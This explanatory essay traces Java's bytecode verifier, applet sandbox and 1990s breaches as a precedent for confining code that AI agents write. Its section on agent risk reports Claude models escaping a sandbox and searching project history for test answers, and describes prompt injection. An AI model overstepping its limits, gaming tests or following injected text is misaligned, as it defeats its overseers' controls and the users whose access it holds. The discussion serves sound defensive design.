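# Java's bytecode verifier and applet sandbox as a precedent for confining code written by AI agents

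## Basic ideas: bytecode, virtual machines and sandboxes

Programs written in the Java programming language are compiled to run on the Java virtual machine (JVM), a program that simulates a simple computer, rather than directly on a processor. The JVM stands between the Java program and the rest of the real computer, including its files, memory and network connection. A sandbox is any arrangement that limits what a program can read, change or contact. The JVM had a built-in sandbox so that a web browser could run small programs, called applets, from sites the visitor had no reason to trust.

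AI models now write programs too, and often run them immediately as steps in a longer task. A model that works this way, using tools over many steps, is called an agent. Its code poses the same problem as an applet, because someone has to run it without having read it. Which lessons from Java's attempt to confine strangers' code inside a virtual machine apply to code that agents write and run? Where does that evidence suggest the boundary around such code should go?

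### From source code to a running program

Each family of processors executes its own machine code. A compiler translates source code into machine code, usually through an intermediate representation that is simpler than the source and more abstract than the machine code. *The Architecture of Virtual Machines* (Smith and Nair, 2005) describes the conventional arrangement, in which the intermediate form stays inside the compiler and users receive machine code for one kind of processor and one operating system. Java's compiler instead outputs the intermediate form, called bytecode, which consists of compact instructions for an abstract machine. Developers ship the bytecode, and any computer with a Java virtual machine (JVM) can run the same file.

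Leroy, in *Java bytecode verification*, uses a factorial as the example (the factorial of 3 is 3 × 2 × 1). In Java it might look like this:

```
static int factorial(int n) {
    int result = 1;
    while (n > 0) { result = result * n; n--; }
    return result;
}
```

While a method (Java's word for a function) is running, the JVM keeps its data in two places. Numbered registers hold the method's parameters and variables. In this example, register 0 holds `n` and register 1 holds `result`. A stack holds the values for the calculation in progress, and instructions add and remove values at the top. The table traces the bytecode through the first pass of the loop when `n` is 3.

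| Step | Instruction | Effect | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `iconst_1` | push the number 1 | 1 |
| 2 | `istore_1` | move it into `result` | empty |
| 3 | `iload_0` | push `n` | 3 |
| 4 | `ifle` | take the top value; if it is zero or less, jump to step 11 | empty |
| 5 | `iload_1` | push `result` | 1 |
| 6 | `iload_0` | push `n` | 1, 3 |
| 7 | `imul` | replace the top two values with their product | 3 |
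| 8 | `istore_1` | move the product into `result` | empty |
| 9 | `iinc` | subtract 1 from `n` in its register | empty |
| 10 | `goto` | jump back to step 3 | empty |
| 11 | `iload_1` | after the last trip, push `result` | 6 |
| 12 | `ireturn` | hand the top value to the caller | – |

The simplest way to run bytecode is to interpret it. The JVM specification from Oracle, the company that maintains Java, summarizes an interpreter as a short loop: read the code for the next operation, read any operands, carry out the operation, and repeat. Computing the factorial of 3 takes thirty passes through that loop. An interpreter can start immediately, but it is slow. According to Smith and Nair, it executes tens of real instructions for each simulated one.

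A just-in-time compiler, which is part of the runtime, recovers much of the speed lost to interpretation by turning bytecode into machine code while the program runs. Red Hat (2021) describes how this works in HotSpot, the virtual machine of Java's open-source edition. Every method starts out interpreted. HotSpot counts the method's calls and loop iterations, and when the total passes a threshold, a compiler starts translating the method in the background. HotSpot keeps interpreting the method until the machine code is ready. If the method stays busy, a second compiler, which takes longer but produces faster code, compiles it again. Compiling everything at the start would make the user wait for little benefit, since most code runs rarely.

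The second compiler also relies on assumptions it cannot prove. Suppose a call could lead to several versions of a method, but the program has so far loaded only one. The compiler can then produce machine code that goes straight to that version without a check, and record that the code depends on there being no other. If the program later loads another version, HotSpot abandons the machine code and returns to the interpreter. These assumptions affect safety as well as speed. The JVM checks a program's bytecode when loading it, and the compiler assumes the result of that check is correct. So a compiler that fails to track its assumptions correctly could turn legal bytecode into machine code that treats an object of one type as if it had another, a failure known as type confusion.

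Even a tiny Java program loads a lot of other code. Azul's *A Matter of Interpretation* gives instruction counts for a program that only adds up the numbers from one to ten. Counted by hand, the loop comes to 98 instructions, but the JVM executed 359,058 because it loaded 412 classes (the units into which Java code is divided), 409 of them before the program's own.

### Breaking the rules, and doing harm within them

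Most JVM instructions specify the type of value they work on (the `i` in `imul` stands for integer), and the JVM behaves predictably only if programs respect those types. Suppose a program could push the number 3 and then apply an instruction that expects a reference, the value the JVM uses to find an object in memory. The JVM would treat 3 as a memory location, so the program could choose which location the JVM used by choosing the number.

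Leroy lists the conditions that bytecode has to meet before anyone can rely on the machine:

- Each instruction gets values of the types it expects.
- The method never takes a value from an empty stack or pushes one onto a full stack.
- Every jump lands at the start of an instruction within the same method.
- The method stores something in a register before reading from it, unless the register holds a parameter.
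- The program initialises each new object before using it.

A runtime could test all of this at every step, but that would slow the program considerably. Java's bytecode verifier instead checks the code once, before it runs. The verifier is meant to guarantee type safety, which means that a program uses each value only as its type allows.

But a program can follow all these rules and still do damage. For example, a method that reads someone's tax return and sends it to a stranger can be correctly typed. Leroy states that verification alone does not make execution secure, because the JVM still has to check array bounds as the program runs, and the library still has to check whether the caller is allowed to open a given file.

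A sandbox's security depends on whether a program can break the virtual machine's rules and on what the program may do while following them. Doing well on one doesn't make up for doing badly on the other. A program that can break the rules can call the library's private methods directly and skip the permission check. Even if it can't break them, it can do harm if it has permission to read every file and contact every address.

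### Two things called a virtual machine

*Virtual machine*, in its older sense, means a software copy of a whole computer. Mendel Rosenblum traces this sense to the 1960s (*ACM Queue*, 2004). Smith and Nair call such a copy a system virtual machine. It runs an entire operating system with all its programs, and supplies them with a virtual processor, disk and network card. The JVM is a virtual machine in the newer sense, which Smith and Nair call a process virtual machine. It runs one program, and starts and ends with that program. Plainer names are *hardware virtual machine* for the simulated computer and *language virtual machine* for the JVM and its relatives.

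Language virtual machines and hardware virtual machines share a name but get their protection from very different sources. A language virtual machine relies on rules about types, enforced by software that runs in the same process and memory as the code it is meant to confine. A hardware virtual machine relies on the processor's memory protection to keep the guest system apart, and a program called a hypervisor steps in whenever the guest tries to touch shared hardware. The guest can therefore contain any machine code, and nobody has to verify it first.

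### Where the boundary can go

A security boundary's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Its size is a rough guide to the risk, since more code leaves more room for mistakes.

Language rules can separate trusted from untrusted code inside a single process with little overhead. The two share memory and can call each other directly, and the only added work is one check at loading and some smaller checks at run time. But the trusted computing base is large. It includes the verifier, the interpreter, the just-in-time compilers and any library code with more privileges than the untrusted program, as well as the operating system and hardware underneath. Krzyzanowski (2020), in *Application Sandboxing*, notes that the JVM relies on a support library written in C, where Java's type rules do not apply, and that people have found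 memory errors there.

The operating system can put a sandbox around a process by restricting its system calls. A running program can calculate on its own, but for anything else, such as opening a file or a network connection, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. Restricting these calls therefore restricts the program, whatever language it was written in. Linux has a filter for this called seccomp. Krzyzanowski points out that seccomp can check which call a program is making and any plain numbers passed with it, but cannot follow a pointer to a piece of text, so it cannot tell one file name from another. Other parts of the kernel have to handle that. Anyone relying on this kind of sandbox has to trust the kernel and whoever wrote the policy. *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the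 Claude models, rates the sandbox's overhead as very low.

A container is a group of processes to which the kernel gives a private view of files, network and other processes, usually with a cap on memory and processor time. The overhead is low, but all the containers on a computer share its kernel. Linux has about 350 system calls. Docker, a widely used container tool, blocks 44 of them by default, according to *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020). A kernel flaw reachable through any of the roughly 300 others could let code escape the container.

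Google's gVisor narrows that opening by putting a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. It handles 237 system calls itself and needs only 53 from the host in its standard setup. According to Anthropic's guide, pure calculation has almost no slowdown, simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that constantly opens and closes files can take 10 to 200 times as long.

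When the sandbox is a hardware virtual machine, the untrusted code has its own kernel, and an attacker who breaks that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To escape, the attacker needs another flaw, either in the hypervisor or in the software that imitates disks and network cards. Rosenblum, a co-founder of the virtualization company VMware, estimates that a traditional hypervisor has tens of thousands of lines of isolation code, compared with hundreds of thousands for the equivalent part of an operating system.

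Virtual machine software varies widely in size. QEMU, which imitates a full set of devices, has more than 1.4 million lines of code, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work*. Amazon's pared-down alternative, Firecracker, has about 50,000. Firecracker runs microVMs, small virtual machines that Anthropic's guide says can boot in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory each. The guide rates the overhead of virtual machines as high, but that rating covers both QEMU and Firecracker.

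How much a boundary lets through and how much code must be correct for it to hold are separate measures. Anjali and colleagues ran processor, memory, network and file workloads on each platform and recorded which of the Linux kernel's 806,318 lines the host executed.

| Platform | System calls open to the host kernel | Host kernel lines executed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | all (about 350) | 63,163 |
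| Linux container | all but 44 | 90,595 |
| gVisor | 53 | 91,161 |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 |

Every isolated platform ran more of the host kernel's code than a bare process did, and gVisor ran the most, even though it has one of the narrowest interfaces to that kernel. This counts against the assumption that moving work out of the kernel leaves less of the kernel to trust. It doesn't rank the platforms by danger, because the workloads were harmless benchmarks and an attacker can't necessarily control the code that runs.

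None of these boundaries prevents a program from misusing the access that the rules allow. For example, Anthropic warns in its guide that an agent behind a network filter can still send data to any address the filter allows.

### Why an agent's code counts as untrusted

An applet came from a stranger. An agent works for the person who runs it, so the grounds for distrust are less obvious.

A model can cause harm by mistake, for example by misreading a situation and writing a command that deletes the wrong directory.

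Another risk is prompt injection, in which an outsider places text where the model will read it, such as a web page or a software project's README file, and the model follows it as if it were part of the job. Any code the agent then writes is in effect the outsider's code, running with the user's access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on a benchmark of such attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, and around 5 to 6% did when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Training the model to resist helps a great deal, but it does not replace a boundary, because an attacker who can keep trying will eventually get through.

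An agent may also take an action that nobody authorised, simply because the action gets the task done. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox in order to finish a job, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. This looks like the hardest of the three to train away by making models more capable. Anthropic's observation is that better models make fewer obvious mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. (The company also counts users who ask for something harmful, but that risk comes with any programming tool.)

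Asking a person to approve each step provides limited protection. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved roughly 93% of its requests, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them.

A boundary works the same way whatever causes the code to misbehave. If a password never enters the sandbox, no program inside can send it out. When the agent needs to use a password-protected account, Anthropic's guide recommends a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that adds the password to outgoing requests. The agent can then use the account without seeing the password, though it can still misuse the account.

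## 1995: how Java's verifier and applet sandbox were designed to work

Java began in a project to write software for consumer electronics. The engineers at Sun Microsystems had planned to use C++ but ran into problems with its compilers and then with the language itself, so they made a new one. According to *Java intermediate bytecodes* (1995), its programs had to be small, fast, "safe" (the paper's quotation marks) and portable.

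Safety became Java's selling point on the web. In February Gosling (1995), in *Java: an Overview*, wrote that the language made it possible to build "virus-free, tamper-free systems". In October Gosling and McGilton (1995), in *The Java Language Environment*, assured developers that users could trust Java applications even when they downloaded code "from all over the Internet". Sun demonstrated Java with HotJava, a browser written in the language that fetched applets from web pages and ran them. Netscape soon licensed Java for version 2.0 of Navigator, then the leading browser. Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996), in *Java Security*, thought Java had the best chance of becoming the standard for programs in web pages, which also made it an attractive target.

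In *Low Level Security in Java*, Yellin names three things that users would not want downloaded code to do: damage the machine or its data, pass information to someone who should not have it, or use so many resources that the machine becomes unusable. Sun's design dealt mainly with damage and leaks and did little about resource use. Dean and colleagues point out that an applet could keep the processor busy or allocate memory until none was left.

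Sun described its defences in *HotJava: The Security Story*, a paper that it shipped with early releases. Spero (1995), in *Re: The problem with Java*, posted the full text to a mailing list so that people arguing about Java could check what Sun did and did not claim. Sun claimed four layers:

- The language and its compiler rule out the usual ways of forging access to memory. Java has no pointer arithmetic, so source code cannot compute an address. The compiler also checks casts, which ask it to treat a value as having another type.
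- The bytecode verifier tests downloaded code against the same rules, in case the compiler did not enforce them.
- The class loader, the component that finds a class by name and brings it into the running program, prevents an applet's classes from replacing the library's.
- Access checks in the library decide which files and network addresses an applet may use.

### Why the browser checks compiled code

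A browser receives an applet as class files, which contain bytecode rather than source code. Yellin points out that HotJava cannot determine whether a trustworthy compiler or an adversary produced a file. Even files from trustworthy compilers can break Java's access rules when used together. For example, a programmer might compile a class called `PurchaseStockOptions` that calls a method in `TradingClass`, and someone might later make that method private. The compiled `PurchaseStockOptions` would still try to call it.

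The verifier therefore accepts any bytecode that meets its rules, wherever it came from, including code compiled from other languages. Java's file format also let a developer include a machine-code version of a method for SPARC or Intel 386 processors alongside the bytecode, but HotJava ignored such versions in downloaded files because it had no way to verify them.

Li Gong led Sun's later redesign of Java security. Gong, in *Java Security Architecture Revisited*, describes verification as a problem of input validation with an unusually awkward input: valid programs lie scattered through an unlimited space of instruction sequences, and no simple formula picks them out. Sun's verifier works in four passes, which Yellin describes:

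1. As the JVM reads the file, the verifier checks the format. The file must start with the right marker, for example, and must not end early.
2. It then checks everything it can without looking at the bytecode. Every class except `Object`, the ancestor of all the others, needs a superclass, and no class may extend one that its programmer declared final.
3. It analyses the bytecode of each method.
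4. When an instruction first refers to another class, method or field as the program runs, the JVM checks that the item exists, matches its description and is open to this caller. It then swaps the instruction for a "quick" version that skips the check next time. Downloaded code may not contain quick instructions of its own.

Leaving the last checks until then spares the JVM from loading classes that the program may never use.

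### Running a method over types

The verifier first splits a method's bytecode into instructions and notes where each one starts. It rejects the method if a jump leads anywhere other than the start of an instruction, if an instruction refers to a register outside the range the method declared, or if the code ends partway through an instruction.

Types are harder to check, and trying every input is impractical because even the small factorial method accepts about four billion integers. James Gosling and Frank Yellin, who devised Sun's algorithm, had the verifier run the method on types instead of values. Where the real machine would have 3 and 1 on its stack, the verifier has `int` and `int`. Multiplying them gives `int`, whatever the numbers are.

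Leroy writes the state of this simulation as a pair (S, R). The stack type S lists the types on the stack from the top down, and the register type R gives a type for each register. Most of the types are Java's own, though the smaller integer types and booleans all count as `int`. The verifier adds `null`, the type of the empty reference, and ⊤ (read "top"), which means a register could contain anything. A register starts as ⊤ unless it holds a parameter.

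The symbol <: means "is a subtype of". If class D extends class C, then D <: C, and a program may use a D wherever it needs a C. Every type is a subtype of ⊤.

Each instruction has a rule that derives the state after it from the state before it. None of the four rules below changes R, so the table shows only changes to the stack. M_reg is the number of registers the method declares, M_stack is the largest stack it may use, and height(S) is the number of types in S.

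| Instruction | Stack before | Stack after | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iadd` | int.int.S | int.S | none beyond the two integers |
| `iload n` | S | int.S | R(n) = int; n lies between 0 and M_reg − 1; height(S) < M_stack |
| `getfield C.f.τ` | τ'.S | τ.S | τ' <: C |
| `invokevirtual C.m.σ` | τ'n ... τ'1.τ'.S | τ.S | τ' <: C; every τ'i <: τi; height(τ.S) ≤ M_stack; here σ = τ(τ1, ..., τn) |

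`iadd` needs two integers on top of the stack and replaces them with one. `iload n` pushes the contents of register n if the register exists and holds an integer and the stack has room.

`getfield` reads a field f, of type τ, from an object of class C. It needs a reference to a C, or to an object of a subclass, on top of the stack, and replaces that reference with a value of type τ. If the verifier finds an integer there instead, its rule for `getfield` does not apply and it rejects the code. This stops a program from making up a number and reading whatever is at that address.

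`invokevirtual` calls a method m on an object. The signature σ gives the types of the arguments, τ1 to τn, and the type of the result, τ. The verifier checks that the stack holds arguments of compatible types with the object beneath them, then replaces them all with τ. It assumes that m respects its signature rather than following the call into m, and checks m separately under the same assumption about the methods that m calls. This reasoning is not circular because a program's first violation of the rules would have to occur inside some particular method, and the verifier has ruled that out for each one.

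When no rule applies to the current state, the verifier rejects the method.

The approach relies on Sun having designed the instruction set so that the types before an instruction determine the types after it. PostScript, a language for describing printed pages, lacks this property because the type of a result can depend on the operands' values. Its `add` returns an integer if both operands are integers and the sum is in range, and a real number otherwise. The JVM has separate instructions for adding integers and adding floating-point numbers. It also has separate instructions for loading an integer (`iload`) and loading a reference (`aload`). Only the verifier needs this last distinction, because the interpreter does exactly the same thing for both.

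### Where paths join

In code without jumps, the verifier can apply the rules to the instructions in order. With a loop or a conditional, a program can reach the same instruction by several paths and with different types. In its security paper, Sun required the types to be exactly the same on every path. Yellin describes a more permissive verifier, which merges the type states from the different paths.

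Suppose classes D and E both extend C. One branch of a conditional puts a D in register 0, and the other puts an E there. Where the branches meet, the verifier records the register's type as C, the most specific type that covers both (their least upper bound). The program can then read any field that C declares. To read a field that only D has, it must first cast the reference to D, and the JVM checks that cast at run time.

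If one branch leaves an integer in the register and the other leaves a reference, the least upper bound of the two types is ⊤. No load instruction accepts ⊤, so the program can overwrite the register but cannot read it.

The verifier merges two stacks position by position and rejects the method if their heights differ. Otherwise, a loop could push one more value on every iteration until the stack overflowed. Sun's verifier also rejects the method when two stack positions hold incompatible types. Leroy notes that it could safely mark the position ⊤ and continue, since the program could only discard such a value.

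Write in(p) for the state before the instruction at position p, and out(p) for the state after it. The verifier needs states for which the instruction's rule leads from in(p) to out(p), and

in(p) = the least upper bound of out(q), over every q that can come immediately before p.

In a loop these states depend on one another, so the verifier works them out by repetition:

1. Start at the first instruction with an empty stack, the parameters' types in the lowest registers and ⊤ in the rest. Put this instruction on a worklist.
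2. Take an instruction off the worklist and apply its rule. Reject the method if the rule does not apply.
3. Merge the new state into the state before each instruction that could run next. If the verifier has not reached that instruction yet, just record the new state there. Reject the method if a merge fails.
4. Put each of those instructions on the worklist if it is new or if the merge changed its state.
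5. Go back to 2 until the worklist is empty, then accept the method.

The verifier treats an exception handler, which is code that runs when something goes wrong, as a possible next step after every instruction the handler covers. When the handler starts, the stack holds only the exception.

The procedure always finishes because merging can only make a type more general, and Leroy's type system has no endless chain of ever more general types. For example, a type might go from D to C, then to `Object`, then to ⊤.

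### Checking the factorial method

The factorial method declares two registers and a stack of at most two values. The verifier finds these types before each instruction:

| Step | Instruction | Stack | Register 0 (`n`) | Register 1 (`result`) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `iconst_1` | empty | int | ⊤ |
| 2 | `istore_1` | int | int | ⊤ |
| 3 | `iload_0` (loop head) | empty | int | int |
| 4 | `ifle`, to step 11 | int | int | int |
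| 5 | `iload_1` | empty | int | int |
| 6 | `iload_0` | int | int | int |
| 7 | `imul` | int.int | int | int |
| 8 | `istore_1` | int | int | int |
| 9 | `iinc` | empty | int | int |
| 10 | `goto` step 3 | empty | int | int |
| 11 | `iload_1` | empty | int | int |
| 12 | `ireturn` | int | int | int |

The verifier first reaches the loop head, step 3, from step 2, with an empty stack and an integer in each register. Step 4 can lead to step 5 or step 11, so the verifier adds both to the worklist. When it follows the jump from step 10 back to step 3, the state matches the one already recorded there, so the merge changes nothing and step 3 doesn't go back on the worklist. Once the verifier has also checked steps 11 and 12, the worklist is empty and the method passes.

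The verifier has processed each of the twelve instructions once. Running the method executes 8,006 instructions when `n` is 1,000, but the check is the same for every input.

If `aconst_null`, which pushes the null reference, replaces `iload_1` at step 5, the stack after step 6 is `int.null`. At step 7, `imul` needs `int.int`, so its rule does not apply and verification fails. The JVM will not run the method, even for a call that passes 0 and would never enter the loop.

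The verifier may have to check a loop more than once, as a different change to the example shows. If we restore step 5 and insert two instructions just before the `goto` to store null in register 1, every instruction in the loop passes the first time through, because register 1 still holds an integer from step 2. But register 1 holds `null` when the `goto` jumps back. Merging `int` with `null` gives ⊤, which changes the state at the loop head, so step 3 returns to the worklist. The new state then spreads to steps 5 and 11, which both try to load register 1 as an integer, and the verifier rejects the method at whichever it reaches first. A verifier that checked the loop only once could have accepted the method. If the method had stored a real object instead of null, it would then have done arithmetic on a memory address.

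The verifier can also reject harmless code. It does not track values, so it must account for branches that the program would never take. Yellin calls it "extremely conservative" and acknowledges that a more sophisticated prover might certify some of the files it rejects.

### New objects and cleanup code

Creating an object takes two steps. The `new` instruction allocates the object and fills its fields with zeros and nulls, and then a constructor sets it up. The program must not use the object between these steps, but it may already have several copies of the reference to it.

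The verifier handles this by giving the object a temporary type that records its class and the position of the `new` instruction. When the constructor returns, the verifier replaces that type with the ordinary class for every copy of the reference in the state. If a loop ran the same `new` twice, the two objects would have the same temporary type, and initialising one would make both look initialised. Sun's verifier therefore rejects code that jumps backwards while the state contains an uninitialised object.

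Leroy points out that type safety does not depend on this rule, because zeros and nulls are legal values for the fields. The rule protects the relationships between fields that the constructor is supposed to establish.

Java's `finally`, which marks cleanup code that must run however a block ends, was harder to verify. Sun's compiler compiled the cleanup code once, as a subroutine that each exit from the block jumped to. One exit might leave a return value in a register where another left an exception. An ordinary merge would set the register's type to ⊤, and code that needed the value afterwards would fail verification.

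Sun's solution was to track which registers the subroutine reads or writes. For the other registers, the verifier restores the types they had before the jump. To do this, it must work out which instructions belong to which subroutine, but nothing in the bytecode marks where a subroutine ends. Leroy finds the JVM specification's account of this process "very informal and incomplete", and later formal work had to fill the gap.

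### What the verifier settles and what it leaves

Each of Leroy's five conditions for reliable execution corresponds to a particular part of the algorithm.

| Condition | How the verifier establishes it |
|---|---|
| Type correctness | An instruction's rule applies only to the types it expects |
| No stack overflow or underflow | The rules compare the stack with its declared limit, and joining paths must have stacks of equal height |
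| Code containment | Every jump must lead to the start of an instruction in the method, and execution must not run off the end |
| Register initialisation | Registers without parameters start as ⊤, which no load instruction accepts |
| Object initialisation | A new object keeps its temporary type until a constructor returns |

If the rules and merges are correct, the state at each point in a running program matches the types the verifier recorded for that point. The interpreter can then skip checking types and stack limits, which makes it faster. Yellin and Gosling applied for a patent on the method in December 1994.

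The stack condition covers only the working stack within each method. A method that calls itself forever can still run out of memory.

Sun went too far in its security paper when it wrote that the runtime "doesn't have to check anything". Several checks depend on values or objects that exist only when the program runs:

- An index must fall within its array. The verifier knows that the index is an integer, but not which one.
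- A reference must not be null when the program uses it to read a field or call a method.
- An object must suit the array that the program stores it in. Java counts an array of strings as a kind of array of objects, so a method that expects an array of objects may receive an array of strings and try to put something else in it. Dean and colleagues point out that the JVM has to test every such store, which means that the verifier is not the only part of the runtime that must be correct.
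- An object must really have the interface through which the program calls it. An interface is a set of methods that unrelated classes can share. Two classes may share two interfaces, neither more specific than the other, so they need not have a single least upper bound. Sun's verifier avoids the difficulty by treating every interface as `Object`, and the JVM tests the object at each interface call.
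- The caller must have permission for what it is asking to do.

Permission covers two kinds of check. The first is on access to private methods and fields. Leroy lists this as a sixth condition on bytecode in an earlier version of the survey, but in Yellin's account the JVM checks it when an instruction first runs. The second is on actions such as opening a file. The library has to decide these each time, because permission depends on the file and the caller.

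### The class loader and the Security Manager

Before the library can decide anything, the JVM has to be running the real library. The class loader gives each network source its own namespace, so two applets from different sites can each have a class called `Account` without getting the other's. The library's classes have a namespace of their own, which the JVM is supposed to search first. An applet that brings a substitute for the library's file-reading class should therefore find that nobody uses it. (Dean and colleagues found that the early releases did not always follow this order.)

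Every class also keeps a reference to the loader that loaded it, so the library can determine where the class came from. HotJava used this to limit network connections. By default, an applet could connect only to the computer that had supplied it. Without this limit, an applet from outside a company could use an employee's browser to reach machines behind the company's firewall. For files, HotJava had lists of what applets could read and write, and it asked the user about most other requests. Netscape gave applets no access to files at all.

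HotJava's checks were scattered and ad hoc. In the beta release of Java's development kit, Sun introduced the Security Manager, a single component that the library called before sensitive operations. It blocked an operation by throwing an exception. The default version blocked all of these operations, so each browser had to supply its own policy.

It was difficult to tell which code had originally made a request. An applet called the library, which might call more of the library, so the immediate request to open a file always came from trusted code. The Security Manager therefore looked back along the call stack, the chain of methods waiting for one another to finish. It searched for any class that had come through a loader other than the system's own, as *Extensible Security Architectures for Java* (Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues, 1997) explains. If there was none, only local code was involved,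 and Sun trusted local code completely.

The early Security Manager could not decide whether to allow an operation just by checking for an applet on the call stack. Gong gives the example of a font file. When an applet displays text, the library has to read the file, which is harmless, but the applet should not normally be able to open the file itself. The applet is on the call stack in both cases, so the Security Manager told them apart by counting the method calls between itself and the nearest applet code. The right count depended on how Sun had written the library, so adding or removing one call could make a decision wrong. Gong calls this setup fragile and blames it for many security holes. Sun replaced it with per-class permissions in 1998.

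These defences are less independent than the word "layers" suggests. The Security Manager is a Java object in the same memory as the applet, and type safety prevents the applet from altering it. Sun acknowledged in its security paper that the file and network rules depend on the guarantees of the other layers.

### Types instead of separate address spaces

Operating systems already separated programs by using the processor to give each process its own address space, so that even a misbehaving process could not read or write another's memory. Sun instead put applets, the Java library and the browser in the same address space and relied on types to separate them.

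Java relied on type rules rather than hardware protection partly for portability. A browser has to run on many operating systems, and Wallach and colleagues note that not all of them gave an ordinary program the control over memory and system calls that hardware protection would need. The JVM's type rules were the same on every system. They also made Java easy to embed in other software, so Netscape could add a JVM to Navigator and run applets inside it, even though Navigator was written in an unsafe language.

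Sharing objects with an applet was also simple. Sun pointed out that Java references work much like capabilities, in that holding a reference gives a program the right to use the object. The browser can give an applet a reference to one object without exposing the rest of its memory, because the applet cannot turn that reference into a different one.

Speed was the other main reason. Wallach and colleagues timed an empty call between two software components on a 180 MHz PC running Windows NT. The call took 0.2 microseconds within one process and 230 microseconds between processes. They also found that sample Java programs crossed between applet code and the more privileged library roughly 30,000 times per second of processor time. These crossings would take up about 0.5% of that time at 0.2 microseconds each, but at 230 microseconds they would add six to eight seconds to every second of useful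 work.

The estimate combines timings from one kind of computer with counts from another, and uses Windows components as a stand-in for Java objects. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge this, and a thousandfold difference leaves plenty of room for error. Where they draw the boundary matters more, because they count every call from an applet to a library class, even one that only gets the length of a piece of text. If each applet had its own copy of the library in a separate process, that call would stay inside the process. Only requests for something outside, such as a file or a network connection, would incur the delay of crossing between processes.

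Wallach and colleagues consider restructuring programs to cross boundaries less often, but object that this takes development time and makes the result harder to use and maintain. That is a fair objection to splitting an applet from its library, but a weaker one to putting both behind the same boundary. The extra copies did not have to be large. In February 1995, Gosling put the interpreter, basic standard libraries and thread support at about 120 kilobytes in total.

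## 1995 to 1999: the first breaches and their causes

*Security Flaws in the HotJava Web Browser* (1995), by two Princeton students, described several attacks on the alpha release of Sun's browser. In November, Marianne Mueller of Sun replied that Sun had fixed all of these flaws in the beta of its Java Development Kit (JDK), which contained the compiler, library and virtual machine. Weller (1995) circulated her full reply in *Java security (reposted from RISKS)*.

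Dean and colleagues, all at Princeton, then carried out a larger study, for which Sun gave them the source code of HotJava and the JDK. They examined both, along with Netscape Navigator 2.0. One of the leaks that Mueller had listed as closed was still open in the JDK and in Netscape. They sorted what they found by kind:

| Kind of flaw | Example | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | An applet holds a lock that the browser needs, and the browser can load no more pages | Library classes exposed their locks to applets |
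| Covert channel | An applet passes data to an outsider inside the names of computers it looks up | The browsers restricted connections but not look-ups |
| Excess information | An applet reads the user's login name | HotJava made no check on requests for the system's settings |
| Implementation error | An applet sends the user's web traffic through a stranger's machine | HotJava kept its network settings in public variables |
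| Interference | One applet stops or slows another | The Security Manager protected only the system's own threads |
| Language and bytecode differ | An applet creates a class loader | The verifier accepted bytecode that the Java language forbids |

Most of these flaws could be exploited without breaking the type rules. For example, an applet could change HotJava's network settings by assigning values to variables that the browser's programmers had left public, and even a perfect verifier would have accepted it.

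Sun gave denial of service a low priority, and Mueller doubted that a browser could ever prevent it completely. Dean and colleagues thought Sun could easily hide the locks from applets, but saw no easy way to limit memory or processor time, since legitimate programs may need a lot of both. An applet could also delay its attack until the user had moved to another page, so that the wrong site would be blamed.

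### A network rule that trusted the wrong server

The sandbox was meant to let an applet connect only to the computer that had supplied it. Computers on the Internet are identified by numeric addresses, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into these addresses. The owner of a domain runs the server that provides the addresses for its names. One name can have several addresses, because a busy site may use several machines.

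The JDK and Netscape decided whether an applet could connect to a machine by comparing two lists of addresses, one for the server that had supplied the applet and one for the machine name the applet requested. They permitted the connection if any address appeared in both. But if the applet requested a name in a domain its author owned, the author's own name server supplied the second list and could include false addresses. An applet could therefore reach any machine the browser could reach, including those behind a company's firewall.

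Netscape and Sun played down the risk. The *Wall Street Journal* article reproduced in *Not So REM_ote* (1996) quotes Mueller calling the chance of such an attack "remote". A Netscape manager says in the article that the attack would require extremely skilled hacking and close knowledge of the target network. Dean and colleagues had already built a working demonstration, which used an old flaw in mail software to run commands on another machine.

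The CERT Coordination Center (1996), which publishes warnings about security flaws, described the fault as a gap between the stated policy and the weaker one that the software applied. Netscape fixed it in version 2.01 by recording the numeric address from which the applet had actually arrived and allowing connections only to that address. McGraw and Felten (1999), in *Jumping the Firewall*, call the solution simple and complete. But Ho, in *A note about DNS Spoofing and the Java Plugin from Sun*, reports that the stricter checks caused trouble for applets that connected through a proxy.

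### A constructor that the language forbids

Java did not let applets create class loaders, because a class loader decides which class each name refers to. Sun enforced this ban through constructors. Every Java constructor must begin by calling another constructor of the same class or of its superclass, so creating any class loader should run the constructor of the library's `ClassLoader`. That constructor threw an exception if an applet was responsible. The Security Manager and the library's class for reading files had the same protection.

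The Java language does not allow a constructor to catch an exception from that first call and continue. The verifier had no such rule, so it accepted bytecode that did this, leaving the applet with a partly constructed object. For many classes such an object would be of little use, but the applet's class loader worked because `ClassLoader` had no fields of its own to set up, and the rest of its constructor needed to run only once, which always happened before the first applet loaded.

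McGraw and Felten (1999) explain in *Applets Running Wild* that Sun and Netscape added a flag to each class loader instead of adding the missing rule to the verifier. Only the library's constructor could set the flag, and a loader without it could not define new classes, so an applet could still create a class loader but could not use it. The change appeared in Navigator 2.02, and later attacks got around it. The flag protected only the class-loader class, while a rule in the verifier would have protected every class whose constructor made a security check.

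David Hopwood, at Oxford University, found another way for an applet to gain the privileges of local code. If the name of a package (a group of related classes) began with a slash, the JVM treated the name as a full path on the user's disk and trusted any code it found there. Netscape stored downloaded files on the same disk, so the JVM could trust code that the user had never installed.

### One name for two classes

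An applet with its own class loader could defeat type safety. Dean and colleagues found that if classes A and B both referred to a class named C, a hostile loader could resolve that name to one class for A and a different class for B. If A then created a C and passed it to B, B would treat the object as an instance of its own C.

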